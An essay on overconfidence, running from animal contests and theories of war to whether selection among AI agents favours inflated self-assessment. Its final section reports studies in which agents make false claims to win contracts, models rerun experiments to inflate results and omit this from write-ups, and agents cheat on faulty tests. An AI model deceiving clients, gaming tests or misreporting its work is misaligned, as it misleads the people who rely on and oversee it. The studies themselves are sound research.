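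In Johnson and Fowler's model, the best bias depends on how badly an agent misjudges its rival. An animal that ignores its rival's strength can still overrate itself, but the model would not explain why, because errors about the rival can't affect what the animal does. The model's explanation suits killifish better because they appear to compare sizes. The smaller fish retreats earlier when its opponent is larger.

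### Learning without overconfidence

Winner and loser effects don't by themselves show that animals are overconfident. Like the drivers who hadn't crashed, the winners in the two-type example are right to think better of themselves, since 65% of them are strong. The losers think worse of themselves, which keeps the average belief at 50%. Beliefs stay accurate on average even when losers stop fighting. About 22% of the animals that give up after losing their first two fights are strong, which matches the chance they give themselves.

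Animals assigned to win overrate themselves because the experimenter has given them misleading evidence. Perkes and Laskowski found that errors in their simulated animals' self-assessments shrank rapidly as the animals fought more, unlike the fixed bias $k$ in Johnson and Fowler's model. Fights also became less intense because smaller animals learned to yield.

Learning could still produce overconfidence if animals forgot their losses sooner than their wins. If losers in the example returned to a belief of 50% while winners stayed at 65%, the average would be 57.5%. Selection could produce such a difference. In *Loser-effect duration evolves independently of fighting ability*, researchers bred beetles for how long a loss affected them. The duration evolved, with a heritability of about 17%, and shortening it did not change how well inexperienced beetles fought.

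The evidence on memory mostly counts against overconfidence. If sticklebacks forget a win within three hours but remember a loss for six, then for part of that time winners again put their chance of winning at 50%, while losers still put theirs at 35%. The average estimate is 42.5%, so as a group they underrate themselves. Johnson and Fowler's model is consistent with this only if the harm from fighting usually outweighs the value of the prize.

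Easy wins are a more plausible source of overconfidence. Killifish became bolder after beating much smaller fish, although such wins are weak evidence of strength. Suppose animals in the two-type example fought only weak rivals but learned from each result as if their opponent had been chosen at random. They would win 65% of their first fights, and their average belief that they were strong would rise to 54.5%, although only half of them are. An animal that chooses to fight weaker rivals could come to overrate itself this way, even if selection had never favored a false belief.

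## Overconfidence and mutual optimism as causes of war

Most national leaders fight few wars or none, so experience does little to correct an inflated view of their chances. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Each side expects to gain more by fighting than the other will concede, so negotiations fail. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, meaning that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one.

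### How optimism can rule out a deal

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1 unit. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 units in the fighting. A puts its chance of winning at 70%, so it expects a war to be worth 0.6 and won't accept less in negotiations. B puts its own chance at 60% and won't accept less than 0.5. Together they demand 1.1 units, so no division of the territory satisfies both. If A's true chance is 55%, a war is worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B, and both would be better off with any division that gave A between 0.45 and 0.65.

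In general, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chances that the two sides give themselves, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be their costs of fighting. No division satisfies both if

$$p_A + p_B - 1 > c_A + c_B.$$

So optimism rules out a deal only if the two sides' estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100% by an amount greater than the total cost of war. If each side put its chance at 55%, they would demand 0.9 units between them and could still agree. A side can also expect to lose and still refuse every offer. If A puts its chance at 90% and B puts its own at 35%, they demand 1.05 units between them, which is more than the one unit available.

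### Why rational rivals should not agree to disagree

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under broad conditions there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer to war. He assumes that there is one true chance of victory, that leaders don't enjoy gambling, and that the two sides can divide whatever they are fighting over. The last assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because countries can add money or other concessions to a deal, or use lotteries, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. A theory of war therefore has to explain why the two sides fail to find a settlement.

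Blainey blamed optimism on national moods "which cannot be grounded in fact". Fearon accepts that emotion could bias leaders' estimates, and that military analysts might disagree because wars are complicated. But he argues that fully rational leaders could disagree only if each side knew something the other didn't, such as the quality of its own troops.

Rational opponents should not openly disagree, even when they have private information. Economists usually assume that rational people share a common prior, so they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two such people can't "agree to disagree". If their estimates are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on), the estimates must be equal.

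Given what is common knowledge between them, the two countries could be in any of a set of situations. A's secret information sorts these situations into groups, and in every group A puts its chance of winning at 70%, so A's average chance over all the situations is 70%. B's secret information sorts the same situations into different groups, and in every one B puts A's chance at 40%, so A's average chance is 40%. But both figures are averages over the same situations, weighted by the same prior, so they can't differ. Countries with different priors would weight the situations differently and could go on disagreeing.

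Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) illustrates the reasoning with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee, and the one with the higher number wins 1 unit from the other. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, because it beats three numbers and loses to only two. But Bob would reason the same way and play only with a 4 or higher. Against those numbers a 4 can't win, and a 5 is as likely to lose as to win, so after the fee only a 6 is worth playing. Bob works this out too, so if both play, both have a 6, and they tie and lose the fee. They should therefore never play. Likewise, a country whose rival is ready to fight should infer that the rival has seen something encouraging.

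The two countries could also avoid war by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each has a motive to lie or stay silent. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on Germany's leaders, because they knew that Russia had reason to say this even if it was bluffing. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

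Before the war of 1904, Japan had a motive to hide its strength. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about 50%. If Japan had revealed its plans, the Russians might have become less confident, but they could also have prepared better.

A country can make a threat more believable by mobilizing its troops, because a bluffer would be more reluctant to do so. But mobilizing works as a signal only because it creates a real risk of war.

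Rational leaders can therefore be too optimistic before a particular war because their rival is hiding information from them. Like the killifish that experimenters matched with weak opponents, they may be reasoning well from misleading evidence. We can't infer from a war between two optimistic countries that either has a lasting tendency to overrate itself.

### Whether a country can impose peace

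Fey and Ramsay go further than Fearon and argue that mutual optimism can't cause war between rational countries. In their model, either country can choose a settlement, so war occurs only if both stand firm. The terms of the settlement may depend on how strong the countries really are, but not on which of them chose to settle. Both sides know when war is about to begin.

Their proof uses an average, as Aumann's does. Consider all the situations in which war would occur. Averaged over these, A's chance of winning must be at least its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting, or A would have chosen the settlement. The same is true of B. The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares, so adding the conditions together gives

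$$1 \ge 1 + c_A + c_B,$$

which is impossible if war is costly.

The result holds under some kinds of irrationality, such as ignoring bad news, because a leader who ignores a report falls back on his earlier belief, which was unbiased. It can fail if the leaders have different priors. If a leader has always been sure that his soldiers are braver, the enemy's readiness to fight may only convince him that the enemy is deluded. Johnson and Fowler's agents effectively have different priors, since each adds a fixed amount to its estimate of its own strength whatever the evidence.

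Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that optimism does lead rational countries to war in ordinary bargaining models. Suppose country D is dissatisfied with its share of a territory, and country S can make it one offer, which D either accepts or answers by fighting. D knows whether it is strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 25% chance, but S doesn't. If each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the territory by fighting, a strong D will accept any offer of at least 65% of the territory, and a weak D will accept any offer of at least 15%.

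S could guarantee peace by offering 0.65, which would leave it with 0.35. But if it thinks there is a 40% chance that D is strong, it does better to offer 0.15. A weak D accepts that offer, leaving S with 0.85, while a strong D goes to war, leaving S with 0.15 on average, so the offer is worth 0.57 to S. When war breaks out, S gives itself a 55% chance of winning and D gives itself 75%, so they are mutually optimistic even though both reason correctly. The low offer remains the better choice for S as long as it thinks D is less than about 71% likely to be strong.

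Fey and Ramsay had already objected to models like this one. Once D refuses the offer, S knows that D is strong and would rather give up 0.65 than fight, so S is no longer optimistic when the war begins. In their view, war occurs only because the model doesn't let S make a better offer after the refusal.

Slantchev and Tarar answer that S can remain optimistic after a refusal if D might also be moderately strong. They add that if a hotline always worked, S could keep the peace without conceding anything, because S could make bad offers forever and D could never attack. Fey and Ramsay's own model has the same problem. If war is worth 0.25 to each country and the settlement gives 0.8 to S and 0.2 to D, D would rather fight, but S chooses the settlement and D has to accept it.

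Fey and Ramsay therefore disagree with Slantchev and Tarar about whether a country can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. Alice can impose peace on Bob by declining the bet, but a country can't decline an invasion and can only offer terms good enough to prevent one. Slantchev and Tarar's assumption is therefore more realistic for most wars. Fey and Ramsay's theorem doesn't cover the deer's contest either, because the settlement in the theorem doesn't depend on who gives way. A deer can always avoid a fight by leaving, but then his rival gets everything.

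However, war in the bargaining example can also come from S gambling on better terms. If S thinks D is 65% likely to be strong, it gives itself a 42.5% chance of winning and would rather give up 0.65 than fight, so there is a deal that even a strong D would accept. S still makes the low offer, because it expects 0.395 on average from that and only 0.35 from the generous offer. If D is strong, the war that follows is due as much to this gamble as to S's optimism. If S thinks D is 80% likely to be strong, S and a strong D still put their chances of winning at a combined 110%, but S makes the generous offer and there is no war. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, conclude that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor sufficient for one.

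### Military incompetence

In *Is military incompetence adaptive?* (1999), the anthropologist Richard Wrangham proposes that armies overrate themselves and that this may benefit them. He distinguishes raids, in which only one side can assess the other, from battles, in which both can. Raiders seem to judge their chances accurately and suffer few losses. In battles, both sides often have positive illusions and expect to win. He calls this failure to judge the odds "military incompetence", as when a much weaker force fights when it could have avoided battle.

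Raiders' accuracy suggests that people aren't simply bad at judging fights. It also fits the contest model's prediction that people overrate themselves less when they know more about a rival. But if raiders attack only easy targets, even overconfident raiders would usually be right.

Wrangham suggested that illusions could help soldiers strengthen their resolve or bluff the enemy. *Is military incompetence adaptive? An empirical test with risk-taking behaviour in modern warfare* (Johnson, Wrangham and Rosen, 2002) compared these explanations using data on battles. The data fit the bluffing explanation better but didn't rule out others.

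Dominic Johnson applied the theory to national leaders in his 2004 book *Overconfidence and War*. *Fortune Favours the Bold* cites case studies in which leaders' confidence during a crisis correlated with whether war broke out. Such confidence is hard to measure, though, because a leader who has already decided on war has good reason to sound sure of victory.

War games avoid part of this problem, because players can say what they expect without having to rally a nation. In experimental games that Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues reported in 2006, overconfident players were more likely to attack without provocation. This doesn't establish that confidence caused the attacks, since a player who enjoys fighting might both overrate himself and attack more.

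The outcomes of real wars are weaker evidence. According to *Fortune Favours the Bold*, countries that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and since 1945 they have lost most of them. But a country with much to gain may sensibly start a war that it has only a 40% chance of winning, just as the deer may sensibly enter such a fight.

### A simulated world of competing states

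The simulation in *Fortune Favours the Bold* tests whether overconfident states can survive even though they start extra wars against stronger opponents. It begins with 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state multiplies its own resources by a confidence factor $\alpha$ when it judges its strength, so a state with $\alpha = 2$ thinks it is twice as strong as it is. It sees its neighbors' strength accurately. At the start, about half the states are overconfident and half are underconfident. Each round then has five steps:

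1. Every state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces.
2. It estimates its chance of defeating each neighbor, and attacks the one it is most likely to defeat if that chance is above 50%.
3. It divides its resources among all its wars, including those its neighbors started, and sends more against larger enemies.
4. The two sides' real resources, together with luck, decide who wins each war.
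5. The winner takes one province from the loser. Provinces that lose their capital, or lose contact with it, become independent states with the same $\alpha$ as before.

Most runs end with a single state. If confidence made no difference to survival, the median survivor would have an $\alpha$ of about 1. Instead, the median was above 1 for all 162 combinations of settings the modelers tried. It averaged 1.6 and ranged from 1.05, barely a bias, to 3.1. States with extremely high or low confidence did badly.

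Overconfident states fought more often, so many were destroyed, but a few won several wars in a row and grew large. Their extra resources made later wars easier to win. Since usually only one state survives, the survivor tends to be one that took risks often and was lucky, like the biggest winners among van Veelen and Nowak's roulette players.

Overconfident states also benefited from attacking weak neighbors at the same time as other states did. The victim had to divide its forces, so each attacker had a better chance than the victim's total strength suggested. More cautious states joined fewer of these attacks and gradually lost provinces to stronger neighbors.

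The result depends on the chance of winning that states require before they attack. If they require less than 50%, the simulation favors underconfident states, and if they require more, it favors overconfident ones even more strongly. As in the contest model, selection can change a state's confidence but not its decision rule. With the 50% rule, a state with $\alpha = 1.6$ will attack a neighbor up to 1.6 times as strong. An unbiased state would behave identically if it attacked whenever it had more than about 38% of the two states' combined resources.

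The main simulations also assume that the loser of a war gives up a province but that fighting itself destroys nothing. In simulations where each war destroyed some of both sides' resources, the survivors' confidence fell as the damage increased, and overconfident states prevailed only when the damage was fairly low.

### How well security officials judge the odds

Overconfidence would matter more for war among the people who advise on it than among voters or students. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

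When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true less than 60% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. The officials were roughly as overconfident as members of the public who took one of the same surveys.

Because these errors are mainly overprecision, another of Friedman's experiments is more relevant to mutual optimism. He asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should have added up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. People may find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false.

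If two countries each asked their advisers "Will we win?", this tendency could make both too optimistic, even if nobody had an inflated view of their own side. But an excess of 10 percentage points would not cause a war in the first bargaining example, where the two sides together lose 0.2 units by fighting.

The surveys measured quick judgments, and governments may correct some of these errors through longer analysis. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident in 1,514 forecasts. Friedman also found that officials did better after spending about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants, mostly because they became more cautious. Even then, their average score was slightly worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. So people can partly correct the bias once they know about it, whether or not natural selection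 produced it.

### Whether selection among states is strong enough

*Fortune Favours the Bold* suggests that competition between states may have favored overconfidence in the past. It doesn't claim that overconfidence still benefits states, since conquest now brings legal penalties, foreign intervention and determined resistance. Even in earlier centuries, a state's confidence would have had to last long enough for selection to act on it. In the simulation, a state keeps the same level of confidence, $\alpha$, forever and passes it on to any state that breaks away, but a real country's confidence may change when a cautious leader succeeds a bold one.

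Changes of leader could easily outweigh the effects of conquest. As an illustration, suppose that overconfident states spread through conquest at a relative rate of 1% a year, but that one state in ten gets a new leader each year, who is equally likely to be overconfident or not. The share $x$ of overconfident states then settles where

$$0.01\,x(1-x) = 0.1\,(x - 0.5),$$

which is about 52.5%, barely more than without selection. If leaders never changed, overconfident states would eventually take over completely. States could also copy successful rivals, but they might copy ones that were merely strong or lucky.

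Selection among states therefore seems too weak to explain overconfident leaders. Leaders may share a general human tendency toward overconfidence, or overconfidence may have helped them reach power. Politicians compete for office far more often than states conquer each other, and *Fortune Favours the Bold* lists winning elections among the possible benefits of overconfidence. It also notes that leaders often gain from a war without personally suffering its harms, so overconfidence could help a politician's career even when it hurts the country.

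## Whether selection among AI agents would favor inflated self-assessment

Selection among AI agents could be much stronger than selection among states, which is weak partly because a new leader can undo in a day what decades of conquest have favored. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and they are usually built on a large language model like those behind chatbots. A developer can make thousands of exact copies of a successful agent and drop an unsuccessful one within hours. Johnson and Fowler say that their model applies to "any replicating entity", and that overconfidence can spread through trial and error, imitation or learning as well as natural selection.

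The contest model requires agents to compete for prizes that only one of them can have, such as a contract, and to lose something by fighting over them, such as computing time. They must also be unsure how capable their rivals are. Success must lead to copying, which can happen when developers train a model on whatever scored well, users choose among agents, or agents imitate one another.

It is easy to arrange for successful AI agents to be copied. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up markets of twenty agents that solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a mutated copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced it. In a market that paid for accuracy, the agents came to answer 94% of problems correctly. In a market that charged them for each piece of text they produced,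 they wrote less and their accuracy fell to 10%. The agents had no memory and never learned the payment rule, so they weren't adapting individually. Selection on one trait can therefore change another unintentionally, and it could change confidence in the same way.

Contested prizes are less common because developers mostly train and test each agent separately, so an overconfident agent usually has no cautious rival to take anything from. The contest model also assumes a fixed rule for when to claim a prize, because otherwise lowering the threshold for claiming would work as well as overestimating one's ability. That assumption is harder to defend for AI agents than for animals, since a developer can tell an agent in one sentence to attempt anything with at least a 30% chance of success. But training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model at once, and it could change the model's estimates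 of its own ability as easily as its threshold.

The effect on self-assessment should depend on whether selection rewards an agent's acts, its confident statements, or the accuracy of its probabilities.

### When only acts count

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading. A penalty for wrong answers would give the model a threshold like the deer's. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right was above 75%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, including GPQA, which consists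 of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, in which models repair real software.

Such tests reward guessing, but a perfectly calibrated model would guess just as often as an overconfident one. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports on training that gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, full credit for expressing uncertainty as well as for right answers. The model had rarely abstained before, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2% in the first test and from 49.4% to 60.9% in the second.

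The new reward is biased in the other direction, toward abstaining. A model could get full credit by never answering, so how often it abstains reveals little about its beliefs. Which questions it skipped is more informative, because they were mainly ones it would have got wrong. The model must have had, or gained during training, some information about which answers were doubtful, and the usual reward gives a model no incentive to act on that information.

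A looser rule can still change beliefs. Some models choose an answer at random according to the probabilities they assign. If such a model correctly gives answer A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance, it will be right 52% of the time. It would be right 60% of the time if it always chose A, so a reward for right answers pushes its probability for A toward 100%. As a measure of the model's confidence, that number is far too high. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that training with this reward will produce overconfidence. The result is overprecision, not an inflated view of the model's ability compared with its rivals.

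Agents can also lose money when they fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts in a row, with a gain of $1 for success and a loss of $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do the work. Before each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. At the end, after seeing their own failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

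GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its inflated estimates only a little, but it adopted a stricter rule for accepting contracts. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of what it was offered, and its profits rose. A developer who copied the more profitable agent would have copied Sonnet 3.5, along with most of its overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were roughly rational given the chances they stated, which is some evidence that the models acted on those estimates.

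### When confident statements win approval

Developers often train models on human approval by building a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then training the main model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared how reward models rated the same answer with a high and a low confidence score attached. Every reward model tested tended to favor the high score, and models trained on human feedback overstated their confidence on five sets of questions. The models tested are now old, but the incentive remains wherever raters prefer answers that sound sure.

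Competition for an audience can also increase other kinds of false statements. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on the preferences of simulated social media users. After one kind of training, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts also became slightly more popular after the same training, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The false statements were about the news, so they aren't evidence of how either model judged itself.

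Bidding for contracts comes closer to the boasts in Trivers's theory. In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), two agents each had a private description of their own skills, limitations and costs, and tried to persuade a client to hire them. The client, another language model, saw only their public statements. After one session, an agent could review it and rewrite its strategy. When the rules allowed deception, one such revision raised a Qwen model's win rate from 12% to 56%, but the model also made more false claims.

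Ying and colleagues describe deception as evolutionarily stable, but a single revision can't establish that a rare honest bidder does worse in a population of deceivers, even after clients have had time to learn to discount what bidders say. The bidders had access to accurate descriptions of their abilities throughout, so they were bluffing. Ying and colleagues interpret some agents' later denials of dishonesty as self-deception, but an agent that lies to a client could also lie about having lied.

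*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that makes the difference between a boast and a belief easier to see. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by luck. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out.

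The models were more candid in their working transcripts. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye conclude that both models recognized the repetition would inflate their results, but are unsure how much of the behavior was deliberate cheating. On this point, at least, only the write-ups were inflated, not the models' own assessments.

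Trivers's mechanism could start to work if developers punished such admissions without checking the results themselves. Agents that wrote honest notes and inflated reports would then do worse than agents whose notes contained no doubts. Some of the successful agents might hide their doubts, but others might have none. A transcript could expose a lie, as a strained voice can in a person, so a false belief would help an agent pass inspection.

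### When accurate probabilities count

Inflated estimates lose if the score depends on how accurate they are. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is $p$ and an agent states $q$, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

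Only the last term of the second form depends on $q$, so honesty gives the lowest expected penalty. If the true chance is 0.6, an agent's expected penalty is 0.24 if it says 0.6 and 0.33 if it says 0.9.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) builds this into training by giving a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the squared error of its stated confidence. With a 60% chance of being right, a model earns 0.36 on average by saying 60% and 0.27 by saying 90%. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence would avoid the penalty but earn nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a logarithmic penalty, which also rewards honest probabilities, can make deliberate mistakes worthwhile. Under that rule, an honest answer at 60% would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the zero for a deliberate mistake.

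Approval can still make a model less honest, because the Brier penalty for a small exaggeration is so small. Suppose raters add 0.002 points for every percentage point of confidence a model states, on top of the Brier penalty. Exaggerating by $k$, as a fraction of 1, then gains $0.2k$ and loses $k^2$, so the best exaggeration is 10 percentage points. A model trained on the combined score would end up somewhat overconfident in what it says.

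Forecasting tournaments show how well AI systems can do when people score their probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared bots with professional forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports a similar statistical tie on another test, ForecastBench.

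Bots could hardly have kept up with professional forecasters if they had regularly given a 75% chance to events that happened a quarter of the time, so severe overconfidence is avoidable in these systems. But a forecasting score reflects knowledge as well as calibration, and predicting world events is a different task from predicting one's own success.

Even a good scoring rule can favor overconfidence if developers copy only the top scorer. Suppose ten forecasters all know that an event has a 60% chance, and nine say so while the tenth says 90%. The tenth gets the best score whenever the event happens, so it wins 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for each honest forecaster. Like the gamblers in van Veelen and Nowak's roulette example, it succeeds by taking a risk that is bad on average. Over 100 independent questions like this, its chance of beating the honest forecasters falls to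 about one in a thousand. Developers who select on long records should therefore get much better calibrated agents than those who copy the winner of a single round.

### How models judge their own chances

Models still overrate themselves on many tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software repairs and asked a separate copy of each model to judge whether the finished work was correct. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) had smaller models guess a hidden word in Contexto, an online game that ranks every guess by its similarity to the answer, and state the chance that each guess would rank in the top 100.

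| Task | Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Software repairs | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Word guesses | Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% |
| Word guesses | Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Word guesses | Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% |

More recent models have the same problem to varying degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on computer tasks before they started. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

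These tasks are hard, and Moore and Healy would expect even someone who reasons well to overestimate their performance on hard tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment also overrated themselves on contracts where they had an even chance of success. Models also sometimes underrate themselves. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates three-quarters of the way through a repair, Claude Opus 4.5 put its chance of success at 17%, below its true rate of 27%.

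The contest theories also require an agent to overrate itself more than it overrates its rivals, and here the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own, so its overly high ratings of finished code would not lead it to claim a prize in a contest with GPT.

Debates test beliefs about a rival more directly. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates among ten models and had each debater privately estimate its chance of winning after each of three speeches. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last ones, but both averages should have been 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were above 75%. AI judges often disagreed about who had won, but the estimates were too high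 whoever won, because two opponents' chances can't add up to more than 100%.

Models that debated copies of themselves put their chance of winning at 64.1% at the start and 75.2% at the end. When they were told that their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. When the experimenters falsely described the opponent as highly skilled, the models started at 63.9%, and their confidence rose by 6.7 points instead of 11.1. This made them somewhat more cautious as the debate went on, but they still overrated their chances.

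The models didn't seem to use confidence to intimidate each other either. When each side could see the other's stated chances of winning, the average opening estimate was 63.5%, no higher than when estimates were private. But debaters couldn't withdraw, so there was little to gain from intimidating an opponent. Visible overconfidence might have more influence in a market where agents could decline contracts and anyone could study a rival by running a copy of it.

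Prasad and Nguyen mention Johnson and Fowler's theory as one possible explanation for the models' overconfidence, along with training on human preferences and training data with too few failures. Their experiment doesn't let them tell these explanations apart, because they measured finished models and didn't select among them.

### Selection and self-assessment in the same experiment

No known study has selected AI agents through contests and measured how their self-assessments changed. Pan and colleagues' word game is the closest. At each stage, the program kept the five best candidates, and the model used them to produce new guesses. This improved the search compared with keeping candidates at random, but it had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the model's confidence, and accurate reports didn't pass from one generation of guesses to the next.

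We can infer little from that result about overconfidence among rival agents. The same unchanged model wrote every report in a run, so selection had hardly any inherited difference in confidence to act on. The guesses also competed only on their ranks, without any decision about whether one should challenge another.

Agents may also copy each other, as people do when they pick up overconfidence from their peers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid, studied how cheating spreads among agents. Agents had to write code for problems in which one of the tests was faulty, and they were told not to write code just to pass that test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. The study traced this difference to the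 team instructions, which included a line telling agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. It also found that cheating spread from agent to agent, but it did not examine how capable the agents thought they were.

An experiment on overconfidence could combine the market of Pilgrim and colleagues with Barkan and colleagues' contracts. Two agents would decide whether to claim each contract, both would lose money if they fought over it, and the instructions of the richest agents would replace those of the poorest. The instructions would need to be able to change both how highly an agent rated itself and how likely it had to think it was to win before claiming a contract. Between rounds, the experimenter would ask each agent to estimate its chances of success on tasks with no rival, and would reward accurate answers separately so that agents gained nothing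 by boasting. These answers would stay calibrated if agents became bolder only by accepting worse odds, but would become inflated if agents became bolder by overrating themselves. The experimenter could then check whether the inflation grew with the value of the contracts and with uncertainty about rivals, as Johnson and Fowler predict.
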